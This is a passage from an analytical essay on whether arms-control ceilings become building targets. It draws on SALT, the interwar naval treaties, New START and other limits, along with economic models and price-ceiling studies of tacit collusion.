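The US programme to put multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) on each missile began before the talks. President Lyndon Johnson authorised it in January 1965, partly because the extra warheads could overwhelm an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming missiles with interceptors. The first flight test took place in August 1968. A ban had to come early, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a missile was in its silo nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown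 seven MIRV tests of its land-based missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the next twelve months.

Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the SALT delegation, wanted both countries to "stop where we are". His proposal would have frozen missile launchers and banned MIRVs and ABM systems. He told the National Security Council in mid-1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

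His agency also calculated that if the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 large SS-9 missiles, which the agency thought possible by 1978, the Soviets could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. The agency forecast the technology well, since the SS-9's successor carried eight to ten warheads. Two members of Kissinger's staff came to favour Smith's idea. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, at first agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but had changed his mind by September.

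Nixon refused to let Smith propose it. In a telephone call that October he called MIRVs the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". The American delegation could not raise the subject in the exploratory talks that winter, and the Soviet delegation did not raise it either.

Congress wanted a MIRV ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. The offer banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections, which the Soviet government was known to oppose. The United States had already run many tests and could have kept making and storing MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment but not testing, which Soviet engineers needed to catch up.

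John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, protested in June that Nixon was heading for an agreement "which almost insures a new round of arms competition". His committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers believed that American intelligence could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors. The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer and began deploying the missiles.

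Kissinger told senators in June 1972, a few weeks after Nixon signed SALT I, that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. Alexander Haig, his deputy, told Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. Nixon could accept a ceiling on launchers because it did not limit the warheads he was relying on.

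Within a year Kissinger was worried, and in March 1973 he told the chief SALT II negotiator that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States would keep its own. Brezhnev refused. In August Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

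In March 1974 he offered the Soviet Union a larger total of missiles and bombers in exchange for a smaller number of MIRVed missiles, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. That demand helps explain why the Vladivostok limits were equal, though not why the two sides settled on 1,320.

Kieninger concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race". His documents support a narrower claim, that Nixon and Kissinger deliberately protected a programme they already had. Kieninger acknowledges that no one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's freeze, because Nixon never allowed Smith to propose it.

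### Weapons promised for military support

A Senate majority was unlikely to approve an arms agreement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed, so the Chiefs had bargaining power with the president, which they used well before the signing. In mid-1971 their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, told Laird in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* that, before talks resumed on 8 July, they wanted to give their views on ABM limits, certain offensive limits and the type of agreement required. That August, in a meeting with Laird and the Chiefs, Nixon said "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

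According to a critique of SALT I published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American think tank, Laird and the Chiefs accepted the agreements only on condition that the United States pursued vigorous research, modernised its forces, and went ahead with the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. This is second-hand evidence from an opponent with an interest in showing that even the administration thought the agreements inadequate by themselves.

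Huisken (1980) partly confirms the account in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*. He writes that by 1972 Laird was convinced that the Soviet Union sought strategic superiority. Laird recommended speeding up Trident and starting work on a long-range cruise missile to show that the United States would match the Soviet build-up. He may therefore have wanted these weapons whether or not the Senate needed persuading.

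The navy was planning the Trident submarine before Nixon signed SALT I, and Huisken describes the B-1 as reasonably well defined by 1969 or 1970, so the conditions did not create either programme. Military support for the treaty probably protected both politically and may have hastened Trident.

The promise won the Chiefs' support in 1972 but did not guarantee them a new bomber. In April 1974 Kissinger privately considered giving up either the B-1 or Trident in exchange for Soviet concessions on MIRVs, according to Kieninger. He gave up neither, but the Carter administration later cancelled the B-1.

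### Weapons begun as bargaining chips

The submarine-launched cruise missile has the clearest link to the negotiations. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and flies low, under engine power all the way to its target. The Pentagon proposed this one in June 1972, within a month of the signing of SALT I. New American strategic weapons normally followed a long debate about their purpose, but Huisken writes that neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had a clear or convincing rationale for this one.

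One reason to build was to have something to trade. Early in SALT I, the Soviet Union apparently refused to discuss its sea-based cruise missiles. American officials concluded that it would have little reason to discuss them unless the United States had similar weapons.

By early 1975 the American missile clearly alarmed the Soviet government and the Pentagon had not yet decided what role to give it, so this was the best time for a trade. But interest in the missile was growing in the American armed forces and among European allies, who saw it as a way to offset Soviet missiles and conventional forces in Europe. Some American officials also argued that defending against it would cost the Soviet Union far more than the missile cost the United States. Huisken thinks they overstated this cost because they counted some Soviet air defences that were already planned for other reasons.

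As the cruise missile gained supporters, American negotiators had less freedom to give it up. In 1977 the Pentagon started developing a ground-launched version. After cancelling the B-1 bomber, the Carter administration presented a large force of air-launched versions as a way to offset the growing threat from Soviet land-based missiles. SALT II restricted the sea- and ground-launched versions only through a protocol, meant to last two years, that barred the deployment of those with a range above 600 kilometres.

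ABM systems came closer to being traded. In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a planned twelve-site system. Smith suggested in January 1971 that the United States could use it to persuade the Soviet Union to stop adding missile submarines. The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed together with SALT I, limited each country to two sites and later to one.

The United States gave up less than these figures suggest. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of the treaty's origins, shows that the Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard in August 1969 only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. By that autumn Laird and his deputy, David Packard, no longer expected Congress to pay for all twelve sites in the near future. They began to support a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress would allow the United States.

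### A hedge against the treaty's end

Laird and Packard also expected the ABM Treaty to be temporary. They believed American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet one. When senators seemed willing to fund four sites, the Pentagon tried to get four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation held out for equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger eventually agreed.

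Several of the treaty's provisions nevertheless suited Laird and Packard. The United States could gain practical experience by operating an ABM base. It could test permitted components at agreed ranges, and it could research new technologies but not test them. Either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, a provision that Smith's allies and the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary.

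This hedging made the limits harder to verify than a total ban, under which any test would have revealed a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. *The Purposes of Arms Control* attributes the compromise to the two camps' different time horizons, with Smith's side getting firm limits at once and Laird's keeping the chance to build later.

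In the 1980s the Reagan administration tested the treaty's limits with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on more advanced missile defences. The hedge had preserved the knowledge and legal freedom that such a programme needed, but it had not led the United States to build all that the treaty allowed. Laird and Packard had mainly been concerned with systems that the treaty did not yet allow.

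### What the Soviet records add

*The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that historians have far fewer Soviet documents to work with. The best-known participant is Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who wrote a memoir and whose reports on his private talks with Kissinger have since been published. Citing the memoir, Kieninger writes that the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, avoided the subject of strategic arms when he met Johnson in 1967 because the Politburo had not given him authority to negotiate. Kieninger adds that the Soviet Union was also in the middle of a large build-up, and its leaders wanted to wait until they had reached parity.

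A Soviet diplomat's account is a poor guide to weapons planning, because the military kept such matters to itself. Huisken reports that during SALT I an officer in the Soviet delegation urged the Americans not to tell his civilian colleagues too much about Soviet weapons.

Huisken believed that Soviet leaders wanted an arsenal as large and varied as the American one. They had acquired modern missile submarines and then MIRVs after the United States did, and he expected them to want long-range cruise missiles too. He was judging from outside, when Western knowledge was poor. In 1976, for example, the CIA's new cost assumptions had doubled official American estimates of Soviet military spending.

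The Kataev papers that Podvig used are closer to the planning itself, and they suggest that the programme for land-based missiles came before the ceiling, but they are one official's collection. Kieninger says Brezhnev's reasons for his concessions at Vladivostok are still not entirely clear. None of this evidence settles whether Soviet planners would have gone past 950 submarine launchers if SALT I had allowed it.

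### Did the treaties only ratify earlier decisions?

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that arms control typically confirms decisions governments have already made. His main case is the Washington treaty. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume no great war for ten years, Congress was cutting naval spending, and Katō had concluded that Japan could not build his fleet.

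In 1974 George Rathjens, Abram Chayes and Jack Ruina claimed nearly the opposite, that arms negotiations can stimulate building. Ruina had been one of Kissinger's scientific advisers during SALT I. If treaties confirm earlier decisions, the important programmes should be older than the treaties, but if negotiations stimulate building, some should have begun during the talks or soon after them.

| Programme | Earliest known step | Related agreement | Effect of the agreement or talks |
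|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's eight-eight fleet | Katō wanted to scrap it in 1921 | Washington, 1922 | Ended it |
| American 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruisers | Designers sketched them in 1919 | Washington, 1922 | Fixed their maximum size |
| 23 American heavy cruisers | Congress had approved them all by February 1929 | London, 1930 | Cut them to 18 |
| 35,000 extra tons of American light cruisers | The delegation proposed them in January 1930 | London, 1930 | Created the allowance |
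| American MIRVs | Johnson approved them in 1965 | SALT I, 1972 | Left them free |
| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs | Design work began in 1969 and 1970 | SALT I, 1972 | Left them free |
| B-1 bomber | The design was well defined by 1969 or 1970 | SALT I, 1972 | Gave it political protection |
| American submarine-launched cruise missile | The Pentagon proposed it in June 1972 | SALT I, 1972 | Gave it a purpose |
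| Soviet long-range cruise missile for aircraft | Probably 1975 or 1976 | Vladivostok, 1974 | May have encouraged it |

Judging by dates alone, Costlow is mostly right. Six of the nine programmes began before the agreement, including MIRVs, which added more weapons than anything else in the table. The U.S. Department of Defense's history also dates the main Soviet missile build-up to the late 1960s and early 1970s, before SALT I.

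But a programme can be older than a treaty and still change because of it, as the American heavy-cruiser programme did in 1930. Costlow's other lessons are also hard to reconcile with this rule. He argues that the Washington treaty shifted competition into cruisers and later discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming, which a treaty that only confirmed existing decisions could not have done. His rule fits the weapons a treaty limits better than those it leaves out.

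Most of the evidence for Rathjens, Chayes and Ruina's argument comes from those omitted weapons. The American cruise missile began partly as a bargaining chip and continued after it no longer served that purpose. The Soviet cruise missile is a less certain case. Just after Vladivostok, Kissinger predicted that the Soviet Union would probably give up its bombers to stay within the limit of 2,400. Huisken thinks later SALT II proposals virtually assured the opposite, because they reserved places for bombers with cruise missiles. But the Soviet Union had probably committed itself to such missiles before those proposals appeared in September 1977, so it may have been following the American programme.

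The SALT negotiations also gave officials a reason to continue programmes that had begun for other reasons. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon against pausing MIRV tests because a pause would limit Nixon's options on strategic arms. The next year Kissinger turned down a separate ABM agreement because it would have deprived the United States of its means of pressing Moscow to restrain the Soviet missile build-up.

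## What theory and experiments say about ceilings as targets

Government records show that officials sometimes treated a ceiling as a goal, but they don't show how often to expect this. Simple models can narrow down the answer by showing what a state must want before a ceiling makes it build more. In the closest experiments, economists studied whether legal maximum prices push prices up.

### A state that weighs only its own costs and benefits

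Suppose a government adds weapons until one more would cost more than it is worth, and ignores what other states have. If it prefers 60 missiles and the ceiling is 40, it builds 40. If it prefers 30, it builds 30 with or without the ceiling. It always builds the smaller of its preferred number and the ceiling, so a ceiling can lower its force or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

Several states of this kind can still end up at exactly the same number. Economists call a pile-up at a legal threshold *bunching*. For example, seven navies might each want to build a cruiser of a different size, from 6,000 to 12,000 tons, under a treaty that limits cruisers to 10,000.

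| | Cruiser sizes (thousands of tons) | Ships at 10,000 tons | Average size (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 9,000 |
| The limit only binds | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 8,570 |
| The limit is also a target | 6, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 9,000 |

In the last row, the navies that wanted ships of 8,000 and 9,000 tons also build to the limit, which cancels the whole reduction in average size. Both of the lower rows have a cluster of ships at 10,000 tons. The extra ships there all come from above the limit when it only binds, but when it is also a target, some come from below and leave a gap at 8,000 and 9,000 tons.

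With thousands of taxpayers or banks, a researcher can look for that gap. The Washington treaty's five signatories are too few for that test.

### Why the wish for parity can lift the weaker side

Now suppose two states watch each other. State 1 wants 60 units of weapon A and state 2 wants 30. A treaty then caps both at 40.

When states respond gradually to each other's forces, a cap on the stronger side leads the weaker side to build less, so the treaty restrains both. Rivalry alone therefore does not make the weaker state build more under a cap. Suppose state 2, the weaker one, always builds ten units plus a third of whatever state 1 has. Against 60 units it builds 30, but once the cap cuts state 1 to 40, it builds only about 23.

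The cap leads state 2 to build more only if it values full equality over near-equality, for prestige or to answer critics at home. Suppose each unit beyond 30 costs state 2 $1 billion more than it is worth militarily, and that equality is worth $25 billion to it. Without a treaty, state 2 stays at 30, because matching 60 units would cost a net $30 billion, more than equality is worth. Under the cap, matching 40 units costs a net $10 billion, which is less than equality is worth, so state 2 builds ten more.

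The cap leads state 2 to build up only if equality is worth between $10 billion and $30 billion to it. If equality were worth more, state 2 would have matched 60 units without a cap, so the cap would cut both forces to 40. If it were worth less, state 2 would stay at 30 even with the cap. A state that moderately wants parity is therefore more likely to treat a ceiling as a target than one that wants it intensely.

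Whether the cap reduces the total also depends on its height. With both states at a cap of 40, the total of weapon A falls from 90 to 80. With a cap of 50, state 2 would still find it worthwhile to match state 1, and the total would rise to 100. Any cap above 45 increases the total if both states fill it.

### Moving effort to an uncapped weapon

State 1 has lost 20 units of weapon A under the cap of 40. Suppose it replaces them with 20 units of weapon B, which the treaty does not limit, and each is worth 0.7 of a unit of A. State 1 then has the equivalent of 14 units of A on top of its actual 40. State 2 also has 40 units of A. The total effect is now 94, compared with 90 before the treaty, even though the number of limited weapons has fallen.

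The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Effect of state 1's weapons | Effect of state 2's weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Cap of 40, as above | 40 + 14 | 40 | 94 |
| State 2 stays at 30 | 40 + 14 | 30 | 84 |
| Weapon B is worth only 0.4 | 40 + 8 | 40 | 88 |
| Cap of 35 | 35 + 17.5 | 35 | 87.5 |
| Cap of 50 | 50 + 7 | 50 | 107 |

Substitution alone does not raise the total, which falls to 84 if state 2 stays where it was. Parity alone does not raise it either, because the total would be 80 without weapon B. The total rises only if both effects are present and weapon B is a good enough substitute, which at a cap of 40 means a unit of B must be worth more than half a unit of A. If it is worth 0.7, the cap must be above about 37. The comparison also depends on what state 2 would have done without a treaty. If it would have matched state 1's 60 units,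 the total would have been 120, and 94 is a large reduction.

So far, state 1 has moved all its lost effort into the inferior weapon, which a real government might not do. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) analyse a similar choice in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, where one side builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival gets less from each weapon, which is a reason to buy fewer, but needs more to achieve the same objective. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of its demand for military effect, meaning the percentage change in the amount it buys when the price rises by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of −1, the rival builds the same number of weapons as before. At −0.5 it builds more, and at −1.5 it builds fewer.

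The same reasoning applies to weapon B. If B costs as much per unit as A but is only 0.7 times as effective, each unit of effect beyond the cap costs state 1 about 43 per cent more. At an elasticity of −1, state 1 would want only 42 units of effect, so it would buy very little of B, and the two states' total would be 82. At −0.5 it would want about 50, which brings the total back to roughly 90. If it wanted 60 whatever the price, the total would be 100. The original example, with 54 for state 1, implies an elasticity of about −0.3.

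Substitution should therefore be strongest where a government believes it needs a fixed capability to be safe, and weak for weapons that are useful but optional.

Total effect is also a crude measure of danger. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, favoured forces that could reliably retaliate but could neither carry out a pre-emptive attack nor fall victim to one. By that standard, a total of 94 might be safer than 90 if weapon B were a missile on a hidden submarine, and more dangerous if it were an accurate multiple-warhead missile in a vulnerable silo.

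### Which ceilings governments can agree on

The cap in these examples is simply given, whereas governments choose what to limit and how tightly. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model that choice. One state can arm in secret while the other monitors it. If the monitoring relies only on spies, satellites and similar means, an agreement can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

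The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success leaves the cheater *G* better off than being caught and punished would. The left side is the expected loss. *S* is the value the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and the cheater can lose up to that much if its arming comes to light. Arming comes to light if the attempt succeeds, or if monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which it does with probability τ. The discount factor δ measures how much the states care about the next period.

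The more a cheater could gain, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter much less. This suggests that generous ceilings are easier to agree on than tight ones. But a generous ceiling is also more likely to exceed what the weaker side has, which gives that side a target to build up to.

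The model also helps explain why treaties leave out some weapons. Inspections could make cheating easier to detect, but they might also reveal military weaknesses. In 1932, the British Admiralty thought that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. It did not think capital-ship limits needed inspectors, since small excesses hardly mattered and "large excess would be readily detected". Limits on aircraft were harder to check because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I to better satellites.

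If governments mostly limit weapons they can count from a distance, the weapons they leave unrestricted will often be hard to count. States are then likely to shift to weapons that a later treaty will also struggle to limit, as with MIRVs.

The formula doesn't directly cover ceilings as targets. For simplicity, it includes only two options for a state, arming or not arming, so the state can't choose to build up to a permitted number. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if states could choose how much to arm, and they show in their online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

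A state's preferences should also affect whether it fills its allowance. Downs and colleagues distinguish several games that theorists use to model arms races. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each state prefers to arm whatever its rival does, so it should build up to the ceiling. In a Stag Hunt, each state prefers restraint if it can trust the other to show restraint too, and arms only out of fear. Both states might then stay well below a reliable ceiling, because each knows the most the other can lawfully build.

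### The ceiling as a focal point

A *focal point*, in Schelling's sense, is a choice people make without discussion because each expects the others to make it too. Schelling thought some limits work this way between enemies in wartime. In a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he argues that "no gas" and "no nuclears" are simple enough for both sides to find without talking. A rule allowing ten nuclear weapons has no such advantage, because nothing distinguishes ten from eleven or twenty.

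Signing a treaty makes one number, such as 10,000 tons or 2,400 launchers, stand out from the alternatives, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. A navy that is unsure how many ships it needs can ask for the treaty number, a legislature can judge the request against it, and each can expect foreign governments to do the same. The US Navy's General Board used treaty standards this way in the 1920s, though with little success in Congress.

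Treating a cap as a focal point differs from wanting parity. If state 1 stops at 35 units under a cap of 40, a rival that wants parity builds 35. A rival that treats the cap as a focal point builds 40, because it measures itself against the treaty instead of state 1.

### Evidence from regulated prices

Nobody has run an experiment on arms treaties, but economists have tested a related idea about prices. Suppose two shops would each charge $10 if they competed, but would earn the most together at $20. Both would do better at any shared price in between than by competing, but they can't lawfully discuss which one to charge. A legal maximum of $16 gives them an obvious choice. If both charge it, the maximum will have raised prices above the competitive level. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

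*Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) looks for this effect in American credit-card interest rates of the 1980s, when many states capped the rate a bank could charge. A bank charging exactly the maximum may want to charge more, in which case the cap is binding. The paper's statistical model separates banks constrained by the cap from those that would have charged less under competition but matched it anyway. Knittel and Stango conclude that tacit collusion at nonbinding caps was common in the early 1980s and weakened by the end of the decade as the market became national.

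*Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?* (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan, 2020) reports that the study used bank interest rates from 1979 to 1989. The gap between card rates and the banks' own cost of funds was larger in states with fairly tight caps than in states with none. An ordinary binding cap would have made the gap smaller. States with caps may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer competing banks, so the comparison does not prove that the caps caused the larger gap.

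Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan also assembled quarterly records for about 200 banks from 1975 to 1982, some 4,600 observations in all. They show striking bunching:

- The most common rate at a typical bank was 18 per cent, which was also the legal maximum for roughly 80 per cent of card issuers.
- In 54 per cent of the observations, the bank's highest and lowest rates were both exactly 18 per cent.
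- In 1975 there were smaller clusters at 15 and 12 per cent.
- By 1981, more than 60 per cent of issuers charged every customer 18 per cent.

Bunching at the cap does not by itself show that the cap raised rates that would otherwise have been lower. Card networks were often regional monopolies in this period, and a monopolist that wanted to charge 22 per cent would also have charged 18. But banks that charged some customers less than 18 per cent, and so could move in both directions, did not behave like competitors either. When the cost of borrowing fell unexpectedly, they passed on about 1.5 per cent of the fall to their lowest rate (at most about 9 per cent, allowing for statistical error), so something other than the legal maximum was keeping their rates up.

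Lenders also seem to have shifted from competing on interest rates to competing on the amount of credit they offer, as they do in Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan's model. In that model, going from one lender to twenty raises credit limits by almost 90 per cent but lowers interest margins only a little. This result follows partly from the assumption that lenders collude on rates, which Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan based on Knittel and Stango's findings and their own.

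Two other field studies support the same conclusion. ZEW's *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices*, a summary from a German economic research institute, describes the repeal of maximum markups on fresh fruit and vegetables. Five products had never been regulated, so the researchers could use them for comparison. After the repeal, wholesale and retail prices of the regulated products fell significantly. This is better evidence than the credit-card comparison because it follows the same products before and after the repeal.

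The Knowledge Problem blog post *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study of weekly petrol prices in eight eastern Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007. Prices were higher in cities whose provinces had introduced ceilings than in comparison cities in Ontario and Quebec. The researchers could not confirm collusion because they had no data on individual firms.

### The laboratory tests

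In a laboratory, researchers can impose a price ceiling on some markets and not others, so differences between states or provinces do not confuse the result. Participants act as sellers and choose prices. Engelmann and Normann (2009) ran such a test in *Price ceilings as focal points?* and rejected the focal-point hypothesis. Prices were lower in the markets with ceilings.

That result may have arisen because the markets in this and other early experiments made collusion too hard for any ceiling to help. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, therefore designed their markets to give the effect the best possible chance of appearing. Participants were still as unlikely to collude with a ceiling as without one. Prices in both kinds of market came close to the static Nash equilibrium, the point at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its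 own price.

Engelmann and Müller suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies. If a ceiling does not produce collusion even under conditions that favour it, high prices in regulated markets may have another cause. But a null result in the laboratory doesn't rule out the effect elsewhere. Banks dealt with the same rivals for years and could learn from each other's published rates, while participants in a short experiment have less chance to do either. The experiments do show that people don't converge on a legal maximum just because they can see it.

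### How far banks and students can stand in for states

States resemble the card-issuing banks more than the students in the experiments. There are few of them, they watch each other for decades, and they choose their own advisers and negotiators. The naval powers of the 1920s had at least as much opportunity as the banks to settle on a common number.

However, sellers and states have different incentives. Sellers who all charge a high price become richer, whereas states that all build large forces become poorer. Collusion among sellers raises prices, but its equivalent in an arms race is mutual restraint, because competition there pushes forces up. An arms ceiling could therefore be a focal point for stopping, if both states would otherwise have built past it. The price studies show at most that a legal maximum can coordinate what rivals expect of each other, not that states would want to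 coordinate upward.

The comparison with banks fits armed services better than whole states. Admirals on both sides may gain ships, posts and influence if both navies build up to their treaty totals, much as two banks gain if both charge cardholders 18 per cent. Each navy can cite the other's shipbuilding when it asks for money. Taxpayers bear the cost, as cardholders do. So a ceiling is more likely to become a target where the services have a strong say in the size of the force, and less likely where a legislature resists them.

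### What each mechanism predicts

Any of these mechanisms can bring a state's forces to the treaty ceiling, but they differ in which states reach it and in what happens when the ceiling changes.

| | Who ends up at the ceiling | If the ceiling is lowered | When the limit lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | Only states that wanted more | Their forces shrink | They build past the old limit |
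| Wish for parity | Weaker states too, if they can afford to match | More states can afford to match, but each has less to build | Weaker states fall behind again if rivals pull ahead |
| Focal point | States with quite different needs | They move to the new number | Their forces spread out |
| Substitution | No prediction | More effort goes into uncapped weapons | Effort returns to the weapon the treaty limited |

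The end of a limit should be the clearest test of whether it acted as a target, but forces change slowly. A navy that has built a 10,000-ton cruiser will keep it for 20 years, and its shipyards and officers may have grown used to the type. Japan built much larger battleships after the limits ended in 1936, as we would expect if the limits had been binding.

The American case is less clear. The 1934 act tied the navy's size to the treaty limits, which fits the idea that the limits served as a focal point. But it passed after Japan had built a newer fleet, which suggests that the aim was parity. The 1938 increase shows that American plans had by then exceeded the old ceiling.

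## Missile ranges, test yields and other arms limits compared

Treaty cruisers and the SALT missile forces are well known because states built so close to the limits, which means these cases cannot show how often limits have that effect. Other agreements have restricted the yield of nuclear tests, the range of missiles and the number of interceptors and warheads. States came close to some of these limits and stayed well below others.

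### Nuclear tests below 150 kilotons

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. From 31 March 1976, it barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments said they would observe it.

In the three months before the deadline, the United States conducted several tests of more than 200 kilotons in Nevada. Both countries also had warheads with yields well above 150 kilotons, which they could test only at reduced yield after the deadline. Both therefore had a use for larger tests, and the treaty probably constrained their testing.

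In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union was probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, which travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit, and that its tests as a group were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

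The largest tests came close to the limit, but many tests by both countries stayed far below it, because small warheads and safety experiments need little yield. There is no sign that either country made a small test bigger because the treaty allowed it.

### Missiles with a range of 290 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries set up in 1987, is a set of export guidelines, not a treaty. Its members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, but they can still build such missiles for themselves.

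The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. India and Russia began developing the BrahMos cruise missile together in 1998, when Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. They announced a range of 290 kilometres, with a warhead well below 500 kilograms. India joined the regime in June 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a version that flew more than 400 kilometres. The quick increase suggests that the missile had range to spare, or that the official figure had understated its range. Russia has advertised the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both thresholds, while its own army's version can fly up to 500 kilometres.

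The guideline evidently affected the ranges the two countries declared, and probably limited the actual ranges too. But an exporter gains from declaring a range just below the limit, much as Japan gained from understating its cruisers' tonnage.

### South Korea's changing range limit

In 1979 South Korea accepted limits on its ballistic missiles in return for American help with missile technology. The two governments later loosened the limits several times, and South Korea developed more capable missiles as they did.

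| Year agreed | Maximum range | Maximum warhead | Missile that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | Hyunmoo-1, 180 km |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | Hyunmoo-2A, 300 km |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter range | Hyunmoo-2C, 800 km |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | Hyunmoo-4, reportedly 800 km with a two-tonne warhead |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | Hyunmoo-5, reportedly with an eight-tonne warhead |

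South Korea's missiles grew each time its limits did because the limits were below what it wanted, although the pattern looks like a state treating each ceiling as a target. South Korea had asked for the higher limits so that it could reach more of North Korea. A range of 800 kilometres covers all of North Korea, even from bases in southern South Korea.

South Korea also turned to cruise missiles, whose range the 2001 agreement did not limit if the warhead weighed 500 kilograms or less. Press reports credit one with a range of 1,500 kilometres. Since 2021, warhead weight has changed most visibly, which suggests that a range of 800 kilometres already met most of the country's needs. However, the Hyunmoo-5 could probably fly much farther with a lighter warhead.

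### One hundred interceptors at one site

The ABM Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, allowed each side 100 interceptors at a single site. The United States installed exactly 100 in North Dakota, 30 long-range Spartans and 70 short-range Sprints. The site became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and the army closed it early in 1976. One hundred interceptors offered little protection against thousands of Soviet warheads, and Congress did not think the site was worth its running costs.

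The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow and kept its site. It had 64 launchers there in the 1970s, and the replacement system, which Russia completed in the 1990s, had 100. The Soviet Union and then Russia thus took two decades to reach the ceiling, whereas the United States reached it sooner and then gave up its whole allowance.

The United States left the treaty in 2002. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the old maximum. But they were part of a nationwide defence, which the treaty had banned, so that ban had restricted American plans more than the limit on interceptor numbers had.

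### New START's three limits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set three limits, and each country came much closer to some than to others. From February 2018, each could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each warhead on a missile counted separately, but a bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, as the defence news site TWZ explains.

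The table compares an early count, from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), with the last figures each government declared. The final American figures appeared in The Moscow Times (2023). The final Russian figures date from September 2022, before Russia suspended its participation.

| | Limit | US, September 2011 | US, March 2023 | Russia, September 2011 | Russia, September 2022 |
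|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,790 | 1,419 | 1,566 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 822 | 662 | 516 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,043 | 800 | 871 | 759 |

The United States reached 800 by cutting a larger force. Between February 2011 and March 2022, it cut its total by 324 launchers and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance*. It reduced the missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines from 24 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which removed 56 launchers.

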